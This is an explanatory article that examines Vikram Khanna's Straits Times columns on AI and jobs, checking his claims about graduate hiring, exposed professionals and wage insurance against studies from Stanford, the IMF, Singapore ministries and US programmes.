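# Vikram Khanna's Straits Times columns on AI and jobs

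## Who Vikram Khanna is, and the columns of 2023 and 2025

Vikram Khanna is an economics commentator at The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily. Khanna studied economics at the University of Cambridge, spent seven years at the International Monetary Fund in Washington and joined the publisher Singapore Press Holdings in 1993, according to the Singapore FinTech Festival's speaker biography, *Vikram Khanna*. Khanna wrote first for The Business Times, the group's financial daily, and then for The Straits Times, as associate editor and senior columnist. Khanna is also vice-president of the Economic Society of Singapore.

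Since March 2023 Khanna has written several times about how artificial intelligence will affect employment. Khanna's position has stayed fairly steady. AI will probably create many jobs in the long run, but some people will lose work or income first, and governments should prepare for that. In 2025 Khanna worried about new graduates. In 2026 the focus of the columns moved to well-paid professionals and how AI might create new work.

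Much of this argument depends on the difference between exposure and displacement. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks in an occupation. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of part of its work, because a machine now does it. A highly exposed occupation can lose no jobs, because AI may instead make its workers more productive, which economists call augmentation. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could automate tasks that take up about 25 per cent of work hours. *AI will change only part of your job*, an article from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, explains that this figure is a share of the activities within jobs, not a forecast of how many jobs will go. *New study finds Singapore has ASEAN’s highest share of workers exposed*, from Human Resources Online, reported that the International Labour Organization puts 42.2 per cent of Singapore's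 employment in exposed occupations, against 28.1 per cent in the Philippines, the next highest in South-east Asia. Across the region, only a small share of workers hold jobs at the highest level of exposure.

### March 2023: creative destruction

Khanna (2023) wrote *The coming creative destruction from AI* sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Without a subscription, readers can see only the headline, the standfirst (the summary line beneath the headline) and the opening paragraphs of this column and its September 2025 successor.

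Khanna begins with things AI produced on request: a film script about Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, with a Chinese translation, pictures of the Singapore skyline and of a frog dancing on Changi Beach, and the content for a PowerPoint presentation. He also describes a demonstration in which AI turned a hand-drawn sketch of a web page into a working site. Each job took less than a minute. He then reports that GPT-4 placed in the top 10 per cent on the US bar exam, where its predecessor had placed in the bottom 10 per cent, and in the top 1 per cent on the Biology Olympiad, a competition for high school students. It was also 40 per cent more likely to give factually correct answers. Khanna grants that chatbots make mistakes and have biases, but sees them improving.

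The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the phrase "creative destruction" famous in the 1940s. He argued that new products and methods drive out old firms, skills and jobs, and that this is how capitalist economies grow. The phrase suits a writer who expects trouble first and new jobs later, although Schumpeter's idea doesn't guarantee that people who lose their jobs will get the new ones.

According to the standfirst, the impact of AI could be bigger than that of China joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. China's entry gave shoppers around the world cheaper goods, but many factory workers elsewhere lost their jobs, often in the same few towns, so the comparison brings to mind small gains for many people and concentrated losses. The standfirst gives no figure for the impact, and its warning to policymakers is just as general, saying only that AI "will pose challenges" for them.

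In March 2023, nobody had the data to say how this would affect employment. An AI model's high score on the bar exam suggests that lawyers' work is exposed to AI, but whether law firms then hire fewer lawyers depends on what clients want, what the software costs and who is responsible for its mistakes.

### September 2025: the graduates

Two and a half years later, Khanna (2025) opened *For now, AI is devouring jobs. This, too, shall pass* with the view that AI was already affecting job markets and that new graduates were especially hard hit. This time he had labour-market figures to cite. In Singapore, 46.4 per cent of fresh graduates from private colleges found full-time work in 2024, down from 58.7 per cent in 2023. In the United States, researchers at Stanford University found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment since 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed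 to AI. Employment held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations and among workers in less exposed ones.

Khanna explained this by citing Sumita Tandon, LinkedIn's human resources director for the Asia-Pacific, who had suggested in a podcast that companies were retraining existing staff instead of adding more. He also pointed to new roles, such as AI engineer, for which demand far exceeds supply, so employers struggle to fill them even when plenty of people are looking for work. Tandon's account is an impression from inside the recruitment business and comes without figures, but it locates the problem in hiring, as later research also did.

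The standfirst supports the hopeful half of the headline. It reads "Chances are it will create many more jobs in the future" and adds that the transition will be hard.

### How the Stanford number was made

The 13 per cent comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Their main sample held between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to July 2025. Between 250,000 and 350,000 of those workers were aged 22 to 25. The US government's monthly household survey, the usual source for such questions, covers about 50,000 employed people of all ages, which is too few to track young workers in particular occupations.

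Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure, using existing ratings of how much a large language model could help with each task, and divided them into five equal groups. In the raw data, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent by July 2025 from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers grew. Among health aides, who are barely exposed, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones. In the two most exposed groups combined, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6 per cent from late 2022, while employment of 35- to 49-year-olds rose more than 9 per cent.

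A raw pattern like this could arise without AI. Perhaps young people in exposed jobs tend to work for the sort of firm that suffered most when interest rates went up. To deal with that, the researchers estimated, separately for each age band,

$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \gamma_{q,t} + \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t}$$

where *y* is the number of workers that firm *f* employs in exposure group *q* in month *t*. The term α allows each firm its usual mix of jobs. The term β absorbs whatever happens to the whole firm in a given month, such as a hiring freeze or a lost contract. What remains, γ, measures how far employment in an exposed group has drifted from employment in the least exposed group at the same firm since October 2022. For workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group, it came to minus 12 log points. For older workers the drift was much smaller and not statistically significant.

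So the 13 per cent is a gap between two groups of young workers, and it is about twice the size of the actual 6 per cent fall. It may also be slightly too high, because a drop of 12 log points is a drop of about 11 per cent, and the gap is 13 per cent only when measured upwards from the lower group. The researchers acknowledged that their control, β, would not account for firms over-hiring specifically for exposed jobs after the pandemic and then cutting back. They therefore repeated the analysis without computer occupations, and looked separately at jobs that people can do from home, and the pattern held.

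The researchers also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. They separated occupations where users mostly hand tasks over from those where they mostly work alongside the model. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no such fall where working alongside the model was most common, a pattern that fits an AI explanation better than most alternatives. Pay hardly changed in either group.

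Khanna reports the number accurately but adds a causal claim, writing that the decline is happening "as AI tools automate many routine tasks". Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote only that their results were consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level employment, and they cautioned that other factors might play a part.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have since updated their work in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They found that by June 2026 employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The comparable figure for July 2025 is 15 per cent; the 13 per cent that Khanna quoted comes from a different calculation. The number of employed 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups between November 2022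 and June 2026 and grew about 10 per cent in the other three.

Reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap, with little sign that more young people are losing jobs they already hold. "Devouring jobs" therefore describes the payroll data poorly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement across the economy, and the person affected is typically a graduate who was never offered a job. They suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which textbooks teach and which is mostly what new graduates have, and worse at the tacit knowledge that comes with years of practice.

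They also became more cautious about attributing the gap to AI. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The 13 per cent figure came from an estimate that controlled for each firm's overall hiring. After improvements to their data processing, estimates of this type still point the same way but depend more on the analyst's choices.

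### The case for interest rates

The most serious rival account is based on timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance claims from US states to estimate the risk of unemployment in each of 22 broad occupational groups. People in AI-exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than construction workers, for example. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. After the launch, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off.

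The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates about eight months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the shrinking advantage closely tracks its policy rate. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, exposure to AI appeared to do great damage after the launch. But once they let exposed occupations respond to interest rates differently from other occupations, including ChatGPT's arrival barely improved the model's explanatory power, and its apparent effect was no longer statistically significant.

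Unemployment claims are a weak measure of how new graduates are faring, since a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot file one. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from the class of 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap, too, opened before ChatGPT. Using university syllabi, they also found that after ChatGPT's launch, graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models can handle found their first jobs sooner. That result does not fit easily with a simple story of AI replacing graduates.

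Brynjolfsson and colleagues can reasonably reply that the gap they found remains after controlling for exposure to interest-rate increases, and that it kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. The LinkedIn records that Frank and colleagues used end in December 2024 and the unemployment claims in October 2025, so they miss the most recent stretch. Frank and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with any argument based on dates. AI models were improving before ChatGPT and have improved faster since, and employers hire according to what they expect, so no single month marks when AI began to affect hiring. Interest rates seem to explain the start of the slide well, but its continuation less convincingly.

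Other recent work also suggests that young workers are affected, but does not settle the cause. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data to the first half of 2026, ranks US occupations by how much their exposure rose as AI models improved. The number of workers under 30 fell by 9.3 log points from the first half of 2023 in the top quarter of occupations and rose by 3.0 in the bottom quarter. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the number in the top quarter fell by 16.2 log points, so graduates may not be the worst-hit group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and total employment, while British firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

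### What happened to Singapore's graduates

The Singapore figure is on weaker ground as evidence about AI. It comes from a survey by SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency behind SkillsFuture, the national programme of subsidised adult training. In the official release, *Close To 3 in 4 Private Education Institution Graduates in Employment* (2025), the agency put the fall down to slowing economic growth and weaker hiring demand. It did not mention AI. (The release is dated 26 May 2025. Khanna's "April" matches a slip in the newspaper's own news report by Chan (2025).)

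The survey covers private colleges that teach degree courses in partnership with foreign universities, a fairly small part of higher education. About 2,300 of the graduates who answered were working or looking for work. The 46.4 per cent figure includes only those in permanent full-time jobs. Another 24.2 per cent had part-time or temporary work, up from 18.9 per cent, and 4.2 per cent were freelancing.

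Graduates of the public universities did much better, though their prospects have also worsened. The table shows the share of each year's graduates in permanent full-time work. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from SkillsFuture Singapore's *Private Education Institution Graduate Employment Survey 2024/2025* and its release from the year before. The earlier figures come from HRM Asia's *Fewer grads from private universities find employment within six months*, AsiaOne (2025) and Kok's *AI will affect jobs unevenly. Singapore’s response must be just as targeted* (2026).

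| Survey year | Private colleges | Public universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60.9% | 87.5% |
| 2023 | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| 2024 | 46.4% | 79.5% |
| 2025 | 46.9% | 74.4% |

Khanna chose the most dramatic number available, the 12.3-point drop in the private-college rate in a single year. The public-university rate fell 4.6 points that year. Over the three years, however, the declines were nearly the same, 14 points for the private colleges and 13 for the public universities, so the column did not mislead readers about the direction of the trend. The private colleges had one very bad year and then a flat one, while the public universities declined every year, including 2025.

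If AI were behind the private-college figures, computing graduates should stand out, and they do, slightly. In the newest survey, 67.7 per cent of graduates from information and digital technology courses had found some kind of work, down from 70.0 per cent and the lowest share of any subject. But the share in permanent full-time work rose from 43.4 to 45.2 per cent, while it fell in business and engineering. It is hard to see AI's effect in these figures, and a slump in technology hiring for ordinary reasons would look much the same.

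The wider job market weakened in the first quarter of 2026, when vacancies fell and retrenchments reached their highest level since the third quarter of 2023, according to The Star's *More retrenchments in Singapore in Q1 2026 as job vacancies drop* (2026). Official data for March still showed 32,800 entry-level vacancies for professionals, managers, executives and technicians, as CNA's *Thousands of entry-level PMET jobs are available* (2026) reported. But employers seem to want different things from entry-level hires. Koh (2026), in *Fixing the ‘bottom rung’*, describes firms that once hired junior developers to write routine code and now expect them to check AI-written code for security, logic and business fit. These checks are difficult for someone who has never had the routine work to learn from.

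Singapore's leaders now talk about AI and graduate hiring much as Khanna did in 2025. President Tharman Shanmugaratnam told finance ministers and central bankers in October 2026 that governments must act quickly on the decline in graduate hiring as AI reshapes labour markets, according to AsiaOne's *Don't fixate on one model* (2026). Kok Ping Soon, who heads the Singapore Business Federation, writes more cautiously that AI is "not the only reason" for weaker entry-level hiring, but that it was becoming mainstream just as that hiring weakened. The local data support little more than that. *Measuring AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the outline of a Singapore Management University research project, notes how little rigorous work exists on Asian labour markets.

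### More jobs later?

The best Singapore evidence so far is mildly encouraging for Khanna's forecast of many more jobs. A study that the Ministry of Trade and Industry published in August 2026 found that firms' revenue rose 16 per cent and their employment 8 per cent in the year after they adopted AI, as NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026) reports. Sarah Liu, the study's author, said that new hiring more than offset any job losses. But Liu identified AI-using firms from their online job advertisements, as the ministry explains in *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), and firms that advertise jobs are more likely than others to be growing already. Firms can also grow at their competitors' expense, so gains at firms that adopt AI need not mean more jobs for the country.

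Kok notes that the first gains went mainly to higher earners and mid-career workers, and reached other age and wage groups only as firms built up their AI capabilities. If that sequence holds, new graduates will be among the last to get the jobs that Khanna expects. The government has become less sure that those jobs will come. Tan See Leng, a trade and industry minister, said in August 2026 that AI would matter for Singapore's growth but could not be expected to create jobs as it had in the past, according to NTU's *AI will drive S’pore’s economic growth, but may not fuel job creation* (2026).

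## February 2026: which workers Khanna says are at risk

In *Singapore’s AI push needs a defensive shield to protect workers* (26 February 2026), Khanna argued that the government was doing a lot to help companies use AI but too little for the well-paid professionals who might lose jobs or income because of it.

The column came out two weeks after Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Budget speech, and Khanna begins by praising the Budget. It created a National AI Council, chaired by Wong, and "AI missions" for sectors such as finance and advanced manufacturing. For 2027 and 2028, companies can deduct 400 per cent of their first S$50,000 of AI spending each year from their taxable income, up to S$200,000 a year. Workers get clearer AI courses through SkillsFuture, and those who enrol get six months of free access to premium AI tools.

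Khanna supports Singapore's current strategy, calling it "offensive" because it pursues AI's benefits, but argues that the country lacks a "defensive" strategy for the people who lose out. Wage insurance would be the main element of that defence. Khanna counts training as part of the offensive strategy, while the government treats it as the defence. Gov.sg's *How Singaporean Workers Are Supported Through the AI Transition*, published after a parliamentary debate in May 2026, tells workers that AI is augmenting jobs, not replacing people, and that reskilling and job matching can move them into new roles. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether retrained professionals end up in jobs roughly comparable to their old ones.

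### The occupations Khanna names

Khanna lists computer programmers, accountants, legal assistants and financial analysts as significantly exposed to AI. These are cognitive workers, whose work is mainly analysis, writing, coding or judgment, and most have degrees and good salaries. Earlier automation mostly affected routine manual and clerical jobs, with steps an engineer could write down for a machine to follow. Khanna sees a fundamental shift because generative AI can draft a contract or a piece of code without anyone spelling out the steps. Khanna also thinks these workers may be among the least prepared for sudden displacement, and gives the example of a 50-year-old senior software engineer with dependents and a large mortgage.

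Khanna describes healthcare, early education and skilled trades as safer fields. He wants Singapore to invest in them so that they can take in displaced workers, but he doesn't explain why AI would have more trouble doing this work.

### What the IMF counted

For the size of the problem Khanna relies on the International Monetary Fund, writing that nearly 60 per cent of employment in advanced economies is exposed and that high-skilled workers "face the greatest risk". The 60 per cent comes from Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, an IMF staff paper of January 2024. The exposure scores behind it are older still. Economists published them in 2021, before ChatGPT, after asking online gig workers whether each of ten applications of AI, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, could be used for each of 52 human abilities. The IMF economist Shujaat Khan (2024),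 in *Impact of AI on Singapore's Labor Market*, sets out the arithmetic. The exposure of ability *j* is

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

where *x* is how closely application *i* relates to that ability. An occupation's score combines these numbers, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in the job.

An occupation counts as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations, so about half of all occupations always qualify, however good or bad AI is. The 60 per cent figure therefore means that workers in rich countries are somewhat concentrated in the more exposed half of occupations. It does not measure how much work AI can do.

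Cazzaniga and colleagues add a second score, for complementarity, which indicates whether AI is more likely to help workers or replace them. The score depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much responsibility the job carries for other people and how much training it takes. Judges and clerks are both highly exposed because they work with text. But few societies would let software sentence people unsupervised, so AI will probably assist judges, while clerks are much less protected from replacement. By this measure, 27 per cent of employment in the average advanced economy is in exposed jobs that AI may complement, and 33 per cent is in exposed jobs where it may replace people.

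The IMF paper doesn't support Khanna's claim about who faces the greatest risk. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that the share of people in the replaceable group is broadly similar at every income level, while the jobs that AI may complement are concentrated among high earners. Highly educated workers are therefore the most exposed but also the best placed to gain. The paper does support a more modest claim, that the risk now extends to high earners, whereas earlier waves of automation fell mostly on middle earners. Even this risk has a precedent, since Cazzaniga and colleagues note that the calculator reduced the number of accountants.

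They also give some reason to doubt that professionals are badly prepared. In Britain and Brazil, more than a third of college-educated workers who left jobs in the replaceable group for a different type of job moved into the complementary group. Khanna's point about the engineer's age is better supported, because the same paper warns that older workers may struggle to find new jobs and adapt to new technology. Brookings, a Washington think tank, said in January 2026 that exposure scores alone cannot show which workers would find it hard to recover from losing a job.

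These findings date from early 2024. Cazzaniga and colleagues expected the protection of complementary jobs to change as AI became more accurate and the public grew more used to it, so their figures of 27 and 33 per cent are now best read as a starting point.

### Singapore's exposed workers

The IMF's estimate for Singapore is higher, at 77 per cent of workers in highly exposed occupations. Khan based it on the 2022 labour force survey, which covers only residents. He put 38.9 per cent of all workers in jobs that AI may complement and 38.6 per cent in jobs where it may replace them. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies* (Hennig and Khan, 2025) puts exposure at about half of jobs across the advanced economies of Asia and the Pacific. The International Labour Organization's figure for Singapore is lower still, so the estimates depend a good deal on how researchers define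 exposure.

Khan's broad occupational groups make it possible to check Khanna's two lists. The matching below is approximate, because each group contains many different jobs.

| Khanna's example | Nearest IMF group | Exposure | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Information and communications technology professionals | High | Low |
| Accountants, financial analysts | Business and administration professionals | High | Low |
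| Legal assistants | Legal associate professionals | High | High |
| Healthcare | Health professionals | High | High |
| Early education | Teaching professionals | High | High |
| Skilled trades | Craft and related trades workers | Low | Matters little |

Khanna's choice of exposed occupations holds up well, except for legal assistants. The IMF's grouping may be at fault there, since checking documents is far easier to automate than advising a client. Electricians are safer because their work is mostly physical, so AI has little to offer them. Nurses and teachers can use AI much more, but their jobs are safer because someone still has to be responsible for the patient or the child.

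Khanna does not mention gender. Khan estimates that 49 per cent of women in Singapore work in exposed jobs where AI may replace people, compared with 29 per cent of men, mainly because more women work as clerks and administrative staff. A clerk fits the IMF's description of a worker at risk at least as well as Khanna's senior engineer does.

In May 2026, Li Jia, a labour economist at Singapore Management University, identified a different group of workers as at risk. Li expects AI to leave heavy manual work largely untouched in the near term and to make the judgment of people at the very top more valuable. Li sees the pressure falling on people in the middle, including clerks, junior analysts, paralegals and others doing routine professional work. Li and Khanna agree about paralegals and probably about many accountants, but they differ over senior people. Khanna worries about the 50-year-old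 engineer because a specialist has more to lose, whereas Li would expect many such specialists to gain. Li is also more hopeful about what comes next, and imagines paralegals supervising AI drafts and junior bank analysts checking AI output.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

The best local test so far is the Ministry of Trade and Industry's August 2026 study, which found that employment grew at firms after they started using AI. Its breakdown by pay fits poorly with Khanna's argument, because the early gains among local workers went to those earning S$7,000 to S$10,000 a month. This band includes his examples of a financial analyst on S$7,000 and a copywriter on S$8,000. The number of local workers in the band rose 6 per cent in the year of adoption and was 9 per cent higher a year later. No other pay band, including those above S$10,000, showed a statistically significant change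 at first. By age, the gains went to workers between 35 and 44.

Results were also good in the sectors where the professionals Khanna considers exposed tend to work. Employment rose about 19 per cent at AI-using firms in information and communications and 10 per cent in professional services. In finance and insurance, employment didn't change significantly, but average local wages rose 21 per cent. Liu, the study's author, suggests that better-paid employees do several kinds of task, so when AI takes over one, they can spend more time on the others.

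Still, Khanna could be right despite these results. Liu's search of job advertisements found only 1,555 AI-using firms, about 8 per cent of the total. A company that bought ready-made software and then let some of its analysts go would not have counted as AI-using, and might have been placed in the comparison group. The study would therefore mostly miss companies replacing people with off-the-shelf tools, which is close to what Khanna fears. The data also stop in 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks were widely used.

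The gains are also less certain than the headline suggests. The 8 per cent rise in employment after one year works out at about 7 per cent in the study's annex. From the second year onwards, the effect on total employment is no longer statistically significant, though few firms had used AI for that long. When Liu separated local from foreign workers, the early increase was statistically significant only for foreigners. Locals in the S$7,000 to S$10,000 band gained, but overall local employment did not clearly rise.

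The evidence so far doesn't show AI displacing the professionals Khanna says are at risk, and the evidence on pay mildly suggests the opposite. But it may be too early for displacement to show. A Ministry of Manpower survey of 2,560 private-sector establishments, carried out between January and March 2026, found that AI adoption was still at an early stage and that firms were mostly rearranging work internally.

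### How much pay people lose

Khanna's case depends on both how many professionals lose their jobs and what happens to them afterwards. Khanna writes that displaced workers earn on average 33 per cent less when they are re-employed, and that the losses last for years, but names no study. The closest match is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, which used administrative records to follow workers displaced in mass layoffs in the US state of Connecticut. Their earnings were more than 30 per cent lower at first and as much as 15 per cent lower six years later.

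If that is where the number comes from, it describes the worst period, not a typical salary in the next job. Earnings also fall when people work fewer weeks or hours, so a 33 per cent drop in earnings need not mean a 33 per cent lower wage. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021) describes a similar pattern among workers who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. In the first few months they earned about half as much as before, and after five years they still earned 15 per cent less.

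The second half of Khanna's sentence, about losses persisting, is well supported. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied why this happened to workers in Washington State. Most of the loss came from lower hourly wages, which fell when people lost their jobs and recovered slowly. Moving to lower-paying employers accounted for only 17 per cent of the loss. In fact, 70 per cent of the workers moved to employers whose general pay levels were as good or better, but they were still paid less. This fits Khanna's view that part of what a long-serving employee knows is worth less elsewhere.

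Hanushek and colleagues (2025) estimated each worker's earnings losses after a workplace closure and found that a minority with catastrophic losses pulls the average up. The most common outcome was a total loss over five years equal to about three months' pay, and a fair number of people ended up earning more than similar workers who had kept their jobs. For Khanna's engineer, the question is how likely he or she is to be in the minority with catastrophic losses. University graduates may have more at stake. According to the Chicago Fed, American graduates earned 36 per cent less than comparable non-displaced workers ten years after losing a job, while non-graduates earned 18 per cent less. Some of the graduates' gap comes from raises they never got.

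None of these people lost their jobs to AI. A Goldman Sachs analysis from April 2026 tried to isolate people who had, and its estimate of lost earnings is far lower. Tech Newsday's *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that their earnings fell by a little over 3 per cent and their job searches took about a month longer. The bank also found that many moved into more routine work. A loss that small would hardly justify a new social programme, but the first people displaced by a new technology may not be typical, and other figures on white-collar pay look worse. Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Revelio Labs showing that four in ten American white-collar workers who changed jobs in late 2025 took a pay cut of more than 10 per cent. That was the highest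 share in at least a decade, though AI may not be the reason.

### Whether retraining closes the gap

Khanna thinks workers must learn new skills, and expects those who master AI tools to command premium wages. But training alone may not be enough. A compliance officer, who makes sure that a company follows its industry's rules, cannot easily become a data scientist, and younger, cheaper applicants who know AI tools may have a decisive advantage. Much of the officer's old salary was also for experience that an employer in a new field can't use. Khanna suggests that healthcare and the trades absorb displaced professionals, but the same difficulty applies there, because a compliance officer who retrains as an electrician also starts near the bottom.

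Recent American evidence partly supports this argument. A researcher who had studied US job-training programmes told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that training brought positive returns for workers from AI-exposed jobs. But people who trained for other highly exposed jobs earned 29 per cent less than those who chose more general skills. Data science is presumably one of those exposed fields, so the compliance officer might do better to train for something else. The researcher was cautious in drawing conclusions, and some of the 29 per cent gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each route.

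Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, cite a review of many earlier studies which found that training and similar programmes help older workers less. They add that people need savings to live on while they retrain, and some idea of where the jobs will be when they finish. AI is changing where those jobs will be, which makes them hard to predict.

There is little hard evidence from 2026 on whether retraining works. An opinion column in the Miami Herald that June quotes Molly Kinder of Brookings, who calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". She is judging past programmes, many of them for factory workers, and professionals with degrees may do better. Singapore Budget's *Build A Resilient And Skilled Workforce* reports that more than 600,000 people took SkillsFuture-supported training last year, but that figure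 does not measure what they earned afterwards. Kok, of the Singapore Business Federation, writes that generic AI training will not be enough and that mid-career workers need conversion courses tied to actual vacancies. Li worries that the courses in any large training programme will fall behind the job market. Both are more optimistic than Khanna, but neither assumes that a course by itself will lead to a job.

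### Why an analyst on S$7,000 gets nothing

Since 2025, Singapore's SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme has paid up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lose their jobs involuntarily. According to Mothership (2026), only people who earned S$5,000 a month or less qualify, so a financial analyst who earned S$7,000 receives nothing. Khanna complains that the limit excludes the workers whom AI is most likely to affect.

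Ng Chee Meng, Singapore's labour chief, told Parliament in February 2026 that 60 per cent of applications to the scheme had been rejected as of September 2025, and that exceeding the income cap was one of the reasons. Like Khanna, Ng raised this problem, and he wanted more support for professionals and managers facing retrenchment. The NTUC, the national trade union body, reports that the scheme had helped more than 3,500 jobseekers by October 2025, and that the ministry estimated over 1,600 had found new work. Koh Poh Koon, a senior minister of state for manpower, promised to review the qualifying income once the ministry understood the scheme better.

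Raising the cap would make the analyst eligible, but the payments would cover little of the loss that Khanna describes. S$6,000 over six months is S$1,000 a month, which is a fifth of a S$5,000 salary and a seventh of the analyst's S$7,000. The Ministry of Manpower also describes the payments as support for people looking for a job, so an analyst who accepted a new post at S$5,000 would get no help with the S$2,000 drop in monthly pay.

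## February 2026: the case for wage insurance and a digital dividend

Khanna wants Singapore to offer wage insurance without an income limit. Unlike unemployment benefit, which stops when people find a job, wage insurance starts then. If the new job pays less than the old one, the government makes up part of the difference for a limited time. The analyst who goes from S$7,000 a month to S$5,000 would get back some of the lost S$2,000. Khanna also suggests a "digital dividend", a share of the income from AI that would go to all citizens.

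### How the top-up works

Suppose the old wage was $w_0$, the new wage is $w$ and the scheme pays a share $\phi$ of the gap. The worker's income is then

$$\tilde{w} = w + \phi\,(w_0 - w)$$

If the scheme pays half the gap, the analyst receives S$1,000 a month on top of the S$5,000 salary, or S$24,000 over two years. Income falls by about 14 per cent instead of 29. After two years the payments end, and the analyst is back on S$5,000 plus any raises since. The American programme in Khanna's column paid half the gap for two years, but the column doesn't set terms for Singapore.

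Khanna likes that the payment rises with the loss. Someone whose monthly pay drops from S$7,000 to S$6,000 would get S$500 a month, and someone whose pay drops to S$4,000 would get S$1,500. The money also eases the loss for people with mortgages and children. Because they get it only if they have a job, it gives people a reason to return to work promptly when they might otherwise hold out for a position that never appears.

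Khanna's last reason for wage insurance is that it allows for the possibility that pay may stay lower, instead of relying on retraining to restore it. That is fair, but a two-year scheme covers only the beginning of a loss that Khanna says lasts for years.

People can't buy this protection for themselves because, as Hyman and colleagues note in their study of the American programme, no real private market for it exists. One likely reason is that workers who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it, which would make the policies too expensive for everyone else.

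### What happened in the United States

Trade Adjustment Assistance was a US programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. It normally offered retraining, with unemployment payments for up to three years for those who took it. From 2009, older workers could instead use a permanent wage insurance scheme that did not require training.

The scheme covered only workers who were at least 50 when they started the new job and earned no more than US$50,000 a year in it. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of US$10,000. (Both dollar limits were slightly higher from 2009 to 2011.) Khanna mentions the half share and the two years but not the limits on age, earnings and total payments.

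The age limit made the scheme unusually easy to study. People who lose their jobs just after turning 50 should otherwise be much like people who lose them just before, so a sudden difference between the two groups probably comes from something that changes at 50. Hyman and colleagues looked for that difference in government employment records covering 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

American disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and they draw some people out of work. The researchers therefore looked at workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance and been turned down. At 50, these workers came under the easier disability rules but did not qualify for wage insurance. Subtracting the change at 50 in this group from the change in the approved group should leave only the effect of wage insurance.

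Khanna reports the results accurately. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years and shortened the first spell without work by about three months. Over four years, eligible workers earned more than US$18,000 extra, not counting the payments themselves. That is a large gain, since workers just too young to qualify earned about US$68,600 in total over the same period. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the government recovered its spending because it paid less unemployment benefit and collected more tax.

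The adjustment for disability benefits accounts for a good part of these numbers. Two years after the job loss, employment jumped by 8.8 points at age 50 in the approved group and dropped by 7.7 points in the refused group, and the estimated effect combines the two. Earnings follow the same pattern. In a chart by Hyman and colleagues, workers just over 50 in the approved group are about US$10,000 ahead of slightly younger ones after four years, while in the refused group they are about US$14,000 behind. Without the adjustment, the gain is roughly US$10,000, which is still substantial. The researchers argue that any bias probably makes the estimate too low, since the approved firms were shrinking faster and their workers may have had worse prospects.

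Wage insurance got people back to work sooner, but its effect on employment had disappeared after four years. Hyman and colleagues found little sign that it got people into different or better jobs. Eligible workers were no more likely than ineligible ones to switch industry, although supporters had hoped that wage insurance would help people leave declining industries. This gives little reason to expect it to move accountants into healthcare.

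The rest of the evidence is thinner. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, studied the same programme in Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects. Canada tried a 75 per cent top-up in five cities, with modest results, and a German scheme for workers over 50 attracted too few people for researchers to measure its effect well. Both schemes had awkward rules. The Canadian one required a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the German one made people apply before starting their new job.

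### Whether it would work for Singapore's professionals

Khanna's proposal goes well beyond the American programme it draws on, as his examples show. At the exchange rate in the column, the American earnings limit is about S$5,300 a month. A 50-year-old analyst who took a job at S$5,000 would just qualify, but the ceiling on payments would cut the S$24,000 to about S$12,700. The copywriter whose pay fell from S$8,000 to S$6,000 would get nothing, and a well-paid senior engineer would probably get nothing either.

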